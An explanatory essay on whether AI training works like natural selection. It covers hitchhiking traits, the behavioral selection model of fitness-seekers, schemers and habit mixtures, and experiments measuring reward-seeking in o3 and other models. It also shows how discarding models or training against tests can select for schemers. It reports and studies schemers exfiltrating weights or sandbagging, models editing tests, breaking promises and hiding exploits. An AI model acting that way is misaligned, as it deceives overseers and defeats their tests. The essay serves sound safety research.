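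The questions had four options, which explains the dividing line. Copying a hint that is correct 25 percent of the time is no better than guessing, while copying one that is correct half the time doubles the score. The models had therefore learned a strategy that raised their scores in training, and they kept using it when the hints were wrong.

This makes hint-following a weaker example of hitchhiking than the trait in the table, which never affected the reward. In the terms of Sober's marble toy, training selected *for* copying hints, and the errors came with it. Soubki and colleagues blur the same distinction when they compare hitchhiking to the male widowbird's long tail, which they say correlates with success but doesn't cause it. But in the experiment they cite, males with artificially lengthened tails had more mating success, so the tail itself does seem to help.

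In the third experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a model with about two billion weights, to solve grade-school math problems. They measured its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks that activity into thousands of features. They tracked 15 features: the five most strongly associated with correct answers before training, the five most strongly associated with wrong answers, and five with almost no association with either.

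The researchers measured the features in a middle layer and trained only the layers after it, so a given text always produced the same scores and the transmission term stayed at zero. Over 20 updates, the features associated with correct answers generally grew stronger and those associated with wrong answers weaker. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, although the share of correct answers continued to rise, from about 16 to 63 percent. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

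When the researchers trained every layer, the transmission term was no longer zero. For the features associated with correct answers, its average size was 55 percent of the average observed change, compared with only 2 percent for those associated with wrong answers.

One feature's level fell by roughly 0.05 over the first three updates in each of the three runs, even though selection favored it. Selection contributed about +0.10, because responses in which the feature was strong became more common. But the updates also changed the model's internal activity so that the same responses activated the feature less, which contributed about −0.15. An observer who saw only the total might have concluded that training selected against this feature.

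The estimates for those first updates were shaky because a few responses dominated the calculation. The 512 samples were worth only about 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. The researchers repeated the measurement with new samples and a more direct method, which confirmed the two opposing terms for this feature. But for one of the unassociated features, the direct method reversed the sign of the selection term in one run.

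Because the Price equation is always true, the estimates and the measurements capture the same quantity, and their close match mainly shows that the sampling works. The evidence for hitchhiking comes from comparing conditions, especially those in the table, where only the trait's frequency and its correlation with quality varied.

Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that their equation, like the Price equation, doesn't forecast changes, because calculating ω requires the model both before and after the update. They also propose hitchhiking as a cause of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behavior leads to broader bad behavior, but none of their experiments tests this. To prevent hitchhiking, they suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response shows an unwanted trait. Developers would first have to know which trait to look for, as Cursor's engineers did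 once they noticed the decline in edits.

### Learning rules and evolutionary equations

Some theorists connect learning and selection without treating outputs as the population. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) starts with a population of models that have different weights. If each model has only one weight, selection changes the average weight by the variance times the slope, as in Gardner's version of the selection term.

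Frank then considers what happens as the models become more and more alike. The slope across the population turns into the gradient at a single point, which is what gradient descent calculates. The variance shrinks toward zero, so something else has to determine the size of the step. In gradient descent, this is the learning rate, a number that the engineers choose. Frank writes the general result as:

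Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is the weights, f is the force that improves performance (usually the gradient), and M is a matrix that scales the step in each direction. The bias b covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, M is just the learning rate, b is zero, and the noise comes from using a random sample of the data at each step. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, adds momentum and adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

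Frank describes the law as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis. Processes that fit the law can still behave very differently. As Frank points out, strong selection in biology uses up variation, which slows further change until mutation or some other process restores that variation. Gradient descent on a single set of weights has no such variation to use up.

Replicator dynamics offer a more specific link. This standard model in evolutionary game theory describes how the share of each type in a population changes over time:

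rate of change of a type's share = share × (its payoff − the average payoff)

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) presents a result that Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 about cross-learning, a simple learning rule. After an action earns a payoff between 0 and 1, the rule makes that action more likely in proportion to the payoff, and all the others less likely. The average change in an action's probability is the step size times the right-hand side of the replicator equation, which describes how the shares of competing types change. As the step size approaches zero, chance fluctuations average out, and a single learner's action probabilities follow the replicator equation over any fixed period.

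The match is looser for some other methods. According to Garrido-Merchán, a version of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, leads to the replicator equation plus a term that, like mutation, pushes the probabilities toward equality. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds the replicator form in an idealized, continuous-time version of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

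Plain gradient ascent, however, only resembles replicator dynamics, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows for a model that mixes several fixed behaviors. Training adjusts a score for each behavior, and the model computes each behavior's share of the mixture from these scores. Plain gradient ascent changes each score in proportion to the behavior's share times its advantage over the average reward. If a behavior makes up 1 percent of the mixture, its score changes only a hundredth as fast as it would without the factor of the share. Natural gradient ascent removes this factor and recovers the replicator equation. Under plain gradient ascent, rare behaviors can therefore spread much more slowly than the comparison with evolution suggests, even when they earn high rewards.

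### Where the likeness fails

Mutations arise whether or not they help the organism, while gradient descent calculates which direction of change would improve the score. This difference doesn't rule out selection, since Godfrey-Smith's conditions allow directed variation. Also, if blind mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and fitter variants are more likely to survive, the average surviving change follows the fitness gradient.

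*Genes did misalignment first* credits Oly Sourbut with working out conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent are equivalent. "Equivalent" is too strong, because even when their average steps point in the same direction, the randomness can differ. In gradient descent, an unusual batch of data may push two weights up together, whereas mutations that are equally likely in every direction would make uncorrelated changes to the two weights.

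A more serious difference is that a model's responses all come from the same weights rather than forming separate lineages. If a predator kills one deer, the genes of the other deer stay the same, but reinforcing one response also changes the probability of others, even for prompts that never appeared in training.

This happened in the hint experiment. The 512 test questions always came with wrong hints, and the models were never rewarded for answering them. The models trained on reliable hints still began copying the wrong ones, because what they had learned on the training questions carried over. Under the equation, this counts as selection among the answers to the test questions, although no reward favored one of those answers over another.

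Researchers can also train a language model with a real population of weights, using a method called evolution strategies. They make many slightly altered copies of the model, test each one, and shift the original weights toward the copies that did best. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to models with billions of weights and found it less prone than reinforcement learning to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers intended. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO and found similar accuracy but different geometry. So it can matter whether the population consists of weights or outputs. But even evolution strategies don't maintain separate lineages, because each round combines the results from all the copies into one new set of weights.

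Supervised pretraining resembles selection the least. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the responses that compete, so a response it never produces can't be rewarded. In pretraining, the text comes from a fixed dataset, and each update makes the next word in that text more likely, however improbable it was before. The Price equation still applies, since every possible output has a share of the probability before and after the update. But the model doesn't need to produce variants for the update to compare, so the process is closer to imitation.

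A fixed dataset also doesn't change in response to the model, whereas organisms affect one another's chances of survival. GRPO has a mild version of this interaction, because it reinforces only the responses that score above their group's average.

### What critics of the analogy conclude

Some critics think the differences make evolution a poor guide to what AI training will produce. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, addresses the prediction that AI capabilities will suddenly surge while the methods that kept AI safe stop working. People who expect this often cite how quickly humans pulled ahead of other animals. Pope replies that this happened for reasons specific to evolution. Animals take billions of learning steps during their lives but lose all the results when they die, and each generation changes the balance of inherited traits only slightly.

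During a training run, a model keeps what it learns from one update to the next, so Pope's contrast is sound at that level. The contrast is less clear at the level of the training recipe. When researchers revise a recipe and train a new model from scratch, they discard the old weights, much as an animal's learning disappears at death. When Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, however, it kept that model's weights. Frank calls the first case nonheritable learning and the second heritable learning, and shows that the Price equation can describe both.

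In the LessWrong post *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) similarly objected that gradient descent should be closer to learning within a lifetime than to evolution, because evolution shaped the brain's structure and learning rules, while gradient descent is itself a learning rule. Steven Byrnes agreed in a reply, but argued that evolution still illustrates a general point about learning algorithms. Training a model with a particular reward function doesn't guarantee that the model will have the goal of maximizing that reward, or even know what the reward function is. Byrnes added that one can make the same point with other examples and arguments.

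Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a more pessimistic conclusion in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that natural selection and gradient descent both blindly adjust internal parameters to produce some outward behavior. But the instructions for building a human had to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes. The genome could not encode a complete guide to when lying is advantageous, they argue, so genes that made people genuinely friendly were a simple way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly and can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, which makes such a shortcut less necessary. They conclude that even an AI trained in the conditions of early human life would be unlikely to develop human values.

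The difference in capacity is real, but their account of friendship is speculative, and they say biologists are still exploring guesses about how such traits evolved. The argument also depends on how strongly gradient descent favors one simple, general solution over a large collection of separate patterns. Researchers can test this in trained models without settling how humans came to be friendly.

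## When does training favor pursuing goals over fixed habits?

A lasting goal and a set of habits can earn the same score in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes a way to predict which one a model will end up with. It assumes that patterns inside an AI gain influence when the behavior they cause gets them reinforced. The outcome also depends on what the model was like before that training and on what kinds of patterns a neural network learns easily.

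### How a pattern gets itself reinforced

A cognitive pattern, in their terms, is a computation inside the AI that affects its actions. For example, a robot might have a circuit that makes it more likely to reach out when trash appears in the middle of its view. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would noticeably change the AI's actions in many situations.

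A motivation is a pattern that favors whatever actions the AI expects to bring about a certain result, which can be anything from gaining long-term power to closing every open bracket. The term describes only how inputs lead to outputs, and the AI need not contain anything resembling a desire. The definition also covers habits, since a habit is equivalent to a motivation to perform one particular action in one particular context. Goals and habits therefore lie on a single scale, according to how far the result is from the action itself.

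Mallen and Shlegeris apply this to a coding agent. Its reward for each task is the number of test cases its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second AI that judges the work. In their graph, arrows run from the agent's actions to those two quantities, and from there to the reward. Another arrow runs from the reward to the pattern's influence after deployment, because training strengthens whatever made the rewarded actions more likely. The last arrows lead to outcomes the deployed model might cause, such as long-term power or, in the standard example, more paperclips.

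We can predict how well a motivation will do by finding its object on the graph and checking whether competent pursuit of that object would also increase the pattern's influence. An agent that wants to pass correct tests does well but misses some reward, because some tests are wrong and the reward model also scores outputs on other qualities. An agent that wants paperclips in the distant future can do better if it understands that it must earn reward now to have any influence later.

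Some motivations are harder to classify because they can go together with reward in ordinary conditions and stop doing so once the agent finds a shortcut. For example, suppose the training system also writes each reward to a log file, and the agent wants a high number in that file. If its best option is to write code that passes the tests, the logged number and the real reward rise together. But if the agent can edit the file, it can raise the logged number without raising the real reward.

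### Three kinds of motivation that fit equally well

On this graph, three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum reward.

A fitness-seeker pursues being selected or a close cause of being selected. The most familiar kind is the reward-seeker. Another kind, the influence-seeker, wants influence after deployment. If developers credibly offered a high reward for doing something harmful, the reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that they would then try to train the tendency away. The influence-seeker would refuse so that it could still be selected for deployment.

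A schemer pursues selection as a means to some further goal. Power helps with almost any long-term goal, so Mallen and Shlegeris expect schemers to seek it after deployment. Schemers also have reasons to risk losing their influence, and might do so by copying their weights to an outside computer, bargaining with the developers or deliberately doing poor safety research. They might also mistake a trap for a real opportunity.

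Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its outputs might affect later training, even though no one was trying to elicit this. A schemer would need such reasoning to protect its goals. In the examples they found, though, GLM-5.3 appeared to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended.

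The remaining kind is a mixture of narrow drives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge. One drive might push the agent to pass tests, including faulty ones, while another pushes it to flatter the reward model. Some drives can be simple rules about actions that apply only when a certain signal is present. To show how much can depend on context, they mention a model from an Anthropic experiment that cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in chat.

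If fitness-seekers, schemers and mixtures are all perfectly tuned, nobody can tell them apart by their behavior in training, but they differ later. A fitness-seeker will probably keep following whatever pressures apply where it is deployed, which makes it somewhat more controllable than a schemer. Mixtures are the hardest to generalize about, since some would act after deployment much as they did in training and others might seize power if they could.

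The reason a model cheats affects how worried people should be about it. Mallen argued in May 2026 that people often see a model exploit its tests without asking why. A more capable reward-seeker would have reason to find new and more drastic ways to get reward. A model that cheats because of a few narrow drives, tuned to its training tasks, is much less likely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently.

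### The intended motivation and the starting point

Developers usually want a model that does what people ask, rather than any of these three. When the reward is flawed, such a model earns less than the maximum, because it follows its instructions and won't write special code to satisfy a faulty test.

Developers can fix the reward, or they can change the instructions to match what the reward favors. The second approach is called inoculation prompting. For example, developers might tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable for this task. A model that exploits the tests is then still following instructions, so training is less likely to weaken its motivation to follow them. The intended motivation might also survive if minor unintended drives lead the model to earn reward it would otherwise miss.

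A motivation that earns less reward can still have the most influence after training if it had enough of a lead at the start. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to evidence in Bayesian reasoning, where one multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by the strength of the evidence. If the intended motivation starts with 90 times as much influence as reward-seeking, and training favors reward-seeking by a factor of ten, the intended motivation will still have nine times as much influence at the end.

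Pretraining is the most obvious source of such a head start. A model that has learned to imitate human writing carries much of that behavior into reinforcement learning, although the effect should weaken as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. Simplicity may favor fitness-seekers and schemers, since one general motivation could take fewer weights to represent than hundreds of special ones. Schemers have a further advantage because a great many long-term goals would lead an AI to scheme, while relatively few goals would make it a fitness-seeker.

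Training that rewards speed disfavors schemers, because a schemer has to reason from its distant goal back to the present reward. A reward-seeker can skip that step, and a habit requires hardly any reasoning. A schemer that only earns reward in training might also lose its unused distant goal and turn into a reward-seeker.

These considerations support different conclusions, and Mallen and Shlegeris don't say how much weight each deserves, so the list doesn't provide a forecast. It is useful for spotting bad arguments, such as the claim that a model will have a goal just because that goal would earn the most reward.

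### Why varied training should favor general strategies

The best argument against a mixture of habits is that it does badly in unfamiliar situations. When a coding agent meets a new kind of task, habits tailored to the old ones may not help. If the agent can still work out what would score well, training will reinforce the pattern it used to do so. Training also reinforces a general pattern more often. If there are 100 equally common kinds of task, a habit that works for only one of them is used in 1 percent of attempts, while a general strategy can be used in all of them.

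Mallen and Shlegeris cite pretraining as a precedent, because larger language models rely more on general patterns and less on memorized text. But the tasks have to differ in what earns reward, and a thousand different coding tasks might all use the same reward model and the same sort of test. In that case, a few drives could be enough to earn the maximum reward.

*Physics of RL* (2026), a post on LessWrong, turns the argument into a toy model. It sorts attempts at a task by whether the AI reasons about how to get reward. Three quantities then change during training in each environment:

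- **Propensity, p:** the share of attempts that include reward-seeking reasoning.
- **Reward-seeking skill, s:** the average reward of those attempts.
- **Local skill, l:** the average reward of all the other attempts.

The average reward in an environment is therefore ps + (1 − p)l. As in replicator dynamics, reward-seeking spreads while s is greater than l. But both skills also improve toward the same maximum, each at a speed that depends on how much practice it gets and on its "learnability", the post's term for how easy it is to learn. Gains in one environment also carry over to others, more strongly to similar ones.

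With a single environment, the outcome depends on how fast reward-seeking spreads relative to how fast local skill improves. Say reward-seeking occurs in 1 percent of attempts and earns an average of 0.6, while the other attempts earn 0.4. The gap favors reward-seeking, but local skill gets 99 percent of the practice. If local skill reaches the maximum reward before reward-seeking has spread, the gap closes and reward-seeking stays rare. Reward-seeking becomes dominant when the initial gap is large and local skill improves slowly. It can also become dominant when both start with the same average reward, if its own skill improves fast enough to open a gap.

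Adding environments speeds up the competition between reward-seeking and local skills, because training in each environment also strengthens both in the others. If the tendency to seek reward and the skill at doing so carry over at least as well as local skills do, more environments help reward-seeking win. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between winning and losing is nearly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting propensity multiplies the required number of environments by roughly the same factor. For example, if going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 tripled the number of environments needed, going to 1 in 10,000 would roughly triple it again.

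The post also simulated less uniform environments, represented by points scattered in spaces of 4 or 100 dimensions, with carryover that depended on how similar the environments were. The slope of the line was similar in each version. This is an encouraging sign that a few measurable quantities may govern training, but the result holds only if reward-seeking starts with a higher average skill and transfers no worse than the alternatives. *Physics of RL* proposes experiments to check these assumptions in small language models whose skills researchers can set in advance.

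The toy model also makes the plainly unrealistic assumption that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the attempts that do involve such thinking. In practice, an agent that has figured out what a test checks still has to write the code. According to the post, allowing for this would make reward-seeking easier to reach. But a commenter objects that skill takes effort to acquire, and if reward-seeking merely builds on local skill, a model may gain more by improving that skill directly.

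Another reader observed that arithmetic probably carries over to many environments too, and it isn't reward-seeking. Neither is checking the logs after a failed repair. This seems right. Varied training favors general strategies, but reward-seeking is only one of them. There is therefore a stronger case that varied training favors goal-achieving behavior, such as persisting toward whatever outcome a task calls for, than that it favors any particular motivation behind that behavior.

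Researchers have also begun to measure training pressures in real models. Teun van der Weij is the lead author of *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a paper from the AI safety organization Apollo Research with coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, another safety group. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that aims to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it across different reinforcement learning setups. They argue that such measurements would let people test claims that have so far rested mostly on qualitative argument.

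### A test on OpenAI's o3

Reward-seeking is hard to detect in a real model, because a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend act alike as long as the reward favors the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing what models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores their work.

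The researchers had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about an imaginary world. In that world, OpenAI's grader might prefer one style of Python code while users prefer another. The researchers trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies ordinary coding tasks that mentioned neither preference. The difference between the copies shows whether the grader's or the users' preference has more influence on the code. A fixed habit of writing code in one style would produce no difference.

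The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Besides the grader and users, the documents could describe the wishes of OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law, which served as a control. Early attempts failed because the documents described only one of these. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that the law favored a style and concluded that the leadership must favor it too. The researchers removed this ambiguity by describing two authorities that favored different styles.

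To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method correctly identified all three on short Python tasks. But on three other sets of tasks, it found that the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this to that version rather than to the method, partly because the original model already leaned toward the grader.

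They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which had focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly, no matter which authority opposed it. Their preferences among the other three authorities changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to documents in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on the short Python tasks but mixed on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

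A further experiment tested honesty instead of the trivial styles. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
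|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any of the documents, so its honesty in the other condition seems to depend heavily on what it infers about the grader's preferences. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one in a separate test that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to regulators.

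Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to earn reward on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the grader preferred either loops or a more compact notation. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, which Cursor used to build Composer 2, the shift was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that these models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

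These numbers are hard to explain by habits alone. But the increase during training comes from a single run of one model family, measured mostly on short tasks. A schemer, which pursues reward as a means to something else, could also produce the same results as a model that pursues reward for its own sake. And the experiment compared stages of that run without varying how diverse the training was, so it doesn't test the argument from varied training.

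*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the documents or the training needed adjusting, as theirs did many times. The warning is fair, but it makes the method hard to prove wrong. For now, it is safer to say that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking than that it generally does.

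### Chance, unfinished selection and reflection

Some critics think that a model's motivations depend mainly on the order of events in training, which the causal graph leaves out. For example, a model might try crude cheating early on, get caught, and never try a subtler form that would have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris consider this view somewhat plausible and accept that their causal model would be of little help if it is true.

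In July 2026, Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's starting point affects later training, showed how this can happen even in a toy model. The model uses plain gradient ascent, so an action's score changes in proportion to its probability times its reward minus the average reward. Suppose two actions complete a task and earn a reward of 1 each, while a third fails and earns 0. Their starting probabilities are 20, 10 and 70 percent, so the average reward is 0.3.

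1. The more common successful action gains 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.
2. The rarer one gains 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, although it earns just as much.
3. With a step size of 1, their probabilities become about 25 and 12 percent, and the ratio between them rises from 2 to about 2.15.

As training continues, the ratio keeps rising. Under the replicator equation it would stay at 2, because equally successful types grow at the same rate. The extra factor of probability that slows the spread of rare behaviors also gives the more common of two equally good behaviors a growing lead.

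Starting out more common gives an approach less of an advantage when the rewards differ. Geodesic also considered a model that could solve 80 percent of its tasks honestly or cheat successfully on all of them. Cheating took over when both approaches started out equally likely. When cheating started out rare, honest attempts took over first, and cheating replaced them only after further training. With small samples, luck in the first few steps could push a run toward cheating even if the starting conditions favored honesty.

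Prolonged training can favor the better-rewarded behavior, but it doesn't tend to correct the choice between equally rewarded ones. Fitness-seekers, schemers and well-tuned mixtures are equally rewarded by definition. In another of Geodesic's simulations, runs dominated by good motivations looked identical to runs dominated by bad ones throughout training, and the two diverged only in new situations. Geodesic stresses that none of this proves anything about language models. The toy model also has only one task, so it can't show whether varied training would overcome a head start.

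Present models may also be far from the behavior that would earn the most reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many of them don't learn certain kinds of cheating because they never happen to try them during training. The mechanism is sound, since training can't reinforce a behavior that never occurs, as Soubki and colleagues found in their table experiment. But Mallen and Shlegeris offer no data on how common this is, and some newer models explore a good deal. Højmark and colleagues cite tests by the evaluation group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. METR detected more cheating by that model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

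Reflection may be the behavioral selection model's most serious omission. An AI that reasons at length about what it wants, or exchanges ideas with other copies of itself, could change its aims without any update to its weights. A commenter who selected Mallen and Shlegeris's post for LessWrong's curated list expects reflection to be among the main influences on the motivations of powerful AIs. Mallen agreed in May 2026 that reflection and deliberation might even be the dominant cause, but maintained that the model is quite predictive in the short to medium term.

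Mallen compares this to human culture, which explains many motivations that selection among our ancestors does not. Mallen doubts that current models are stable enough for much of this to happen, because their errors tend to accumulate over very long contexts. Better memory could change that. If every copy of a model can read and add to a shared store of notes, the notes become subject to selection, and those that agents keep copying could shape behavior even if training never rewarded that behavior.

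## What do researchers select when they choose training recipes?

A training run reinforces whatever its recipe rewards, and researchers usually settle on a recipe only after trying many others. Most trials use small models, which take less compute to train. Researchers change one ingredient, train a model and score it on problems it hasn't trained on. They keep the changes that help and try them together on a larger model. They use a recipe for a full-size run only if it keeps its advantage at each increase in scale.

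In this process, called developer iteration, researchers judge each recipe by the models it produces. A recipe's score therefore depends partly on luck in a single run and on how well results from small models predict results from large ones. For example, Cursor dropped a technique after small trials and never tested it at full size.

### How much computing power goes into the search

The best-documented estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing power for research and development at $5 billion. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training. It also reported $1 billion for research, but its accounts spread that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so doubled the figure to $2 billion. The total excludes the $1.8 billion that OpenAI spent on running models for users.

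The most expensive final run was probably GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI estimated that it used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of roughly $400 million. Together, the final runs for all models released in that period cost about $500 million, a tenth of the research and development total.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the calculation for two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

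| Company | Period | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the company's video models, the share falls to about 12 percent.

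OpenAI spent only part of that 90 percent on comparing recipes. The rest paid for synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never released. Experiments also account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Even so, comparing recipes probably costs more than the final training run.

Newer figures cover only totals. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, but that figure includes the cost of serving customers.

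### What the tests reward

A lab that judges recipes by how well models complete long tasks is selecting directly for goal-achieving behavior. One widely used measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, expressed as the time they take a person. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and the length models can handle has recently doubled roughly every four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a result of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what the test could measure. These results show which trait labs are tracking, but they don't measure the effect of choosing recipes, because larger models and longer training also contributed to the growth.

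Much less of the effort goes to safety. Reuters's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026. Anthropic calls the figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. Even if the true figure were twice as high, capability experiments would use most of the computing power.

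Researchers can also choose how directly a recipe rewards results. Under process-based supervision, a judge scores the steps a model takes, whether or not they lead to the desired outcome. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that this weakens selection for motivations aimed at outcomes, but usually reduces performance too. Companies may still adopt it for tasks such as long-term AI research, where the outcome is years away and they can only judge progress. Process-based supervision wouldn't weaken selection for schemers, which would please the judge for the same reason they would earn any other reward.

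### How inspection can oppose training

Developers also inspect a model for unwanted behavior. They run safety tests, read its written reasoning, give it staged opportunities to misbehave, and have other AI systems audit it. If they don't like what they find, they can discard the model or change the recipe.

Some motivations face what Mallen and Shlegeris call a double bind. A reward-seeker's willingness to do anything for reward helps it in training, but also lets developers expose it with a tempting offer and then discard it.

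A scheming model that wants to be deployed has a strong incentive to pass safety tests. It may still fail, especially if developers have good tools for looking inside it. Mallen and Shlegeris see particular promise in these tools because a model can choose its words but has little deliberate control over how its low-level computations look. Even so, accidental changes inside the model can cause an unreliable tool to give wrong measurements.

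### Discarding a model or training it to pass

Developers with a good test for alignment can run it at the end of training and discard any model that fails, or they can make passing it part of the reward. Simple arithmetic shows that these two uses can have very different results, and are not just stronger and weaker forms of the same pressure.

Suppose 10 percent of the recipes on a lab's list produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and fails 90 percent of misaligned ones. The lab picks recipes at random and completes 100 training runs.

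1. Ten of the models are aligned, and 9 of them pass.
2. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of them also pass.
3. The lab discards 82 models and keeps 18, half of which are aligned.

Discarding the models that fail has raised the chance of alignment from 10 to 50 percent, but it takes about 5.6 runs to get each model that passes.

Now suppose the lab penalizes models during training for failing the test, and the test is easy to pass. For every misaligned model that fails, there is one with nearly the same weights that passes and is just as misaligned. Gradient descent will probably find these nearby models. All 100 models then pass, but only 10 are aligned, so passing provides no information about whether a model is aligned.

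The 50 percent figure follows from the assumptions, but the 10 percent figure is a guess about what gradient descent will do. The penalty might steer some models toward real alignment early in training. Still, the figures differ because discarding chooses among models that the test has not influenced, so a pass is still evidence. Similarly, a hospital learns much more from an applicant's right answer to an anatomy question if it did not print the question in the job advertisement.

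How likely a model that passes a test is to be aligned depends heavily on the share of recipes that produce aligned models. If only 1 percent do, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing improves the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, or a chance of about 2 percent. If the errors of several such tests were independent, each additional pass would double the odds again, and a model that passed seven tests would be about 56 percent likely to be aligned.

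Schemers make that independence unlikely, because a model that can pass one test by deception can probably pass others the same way. Suppose that 10 of the 90 misaligned models in the lab with the better test are competent schemers that always pass. Suppose also that additional tests are equally accurate for all the other models and that their errors are independent.

| Tests passed | Aligned | Schemers | Other misaligned models |
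|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| One | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| Two | 43% | 53% | 4% |
| Three | 42% | 58% | Less than 1% |

The first two tests help by removing most of the clumsy misaligned models. The third does slight harm, because it occasionally rejects an aligned model and never rejects a schemer. The numbers are invented, and real schemers would make mistakes, but the example shows how developer iteration could select for schemers even if every test caught nine out of ten ordinary failures.

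### Why the simple calculation can mislead

Cost is the most practical problem. A GPT-4.5 training run cost an estimated $400 million, so 5.6 such runs would cost about $2.2 billion, nearly half of what OpenAI spent on research and development computing in 2024. Labs can afford to discard many small models but very few large ones, and a recipe that produces an aligned small model might not produce an aligned large one.

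Recipes also tend to fail together. The same community of researchers thinks of them, and many differ only in a few settings. In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that alignment is easy and every recipe works, and a 90 percent chance that none does. The test is as accurate as before, but the meaning of a pass now depends on how many models failed first:

- If the first model passes, there is a 50 percent chance that it is aligned.
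- If one model fails and the next passes, the chance is 10 percent.
- If two fail and the third passes, it is about 1 percent.

A lab that keeps trying will eventually produce a model that passes, even if none of its recipes work. Real recipes presumably fall between this case and complete independence, so developers should be more suspicious of a model that passes after a long series of failures.

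The calculation also assumes that the lab picks its next recipe at random. In practice, researchers study the scores to design the next recipe, so the test regains some influence on development. This influence is usually much weaker than that of training on the test. Picking the best of 100 recipes conveys at most 6.6 bits of information about the test, whereas gradient descent can use the test to adjust billions of weights thousands of times.

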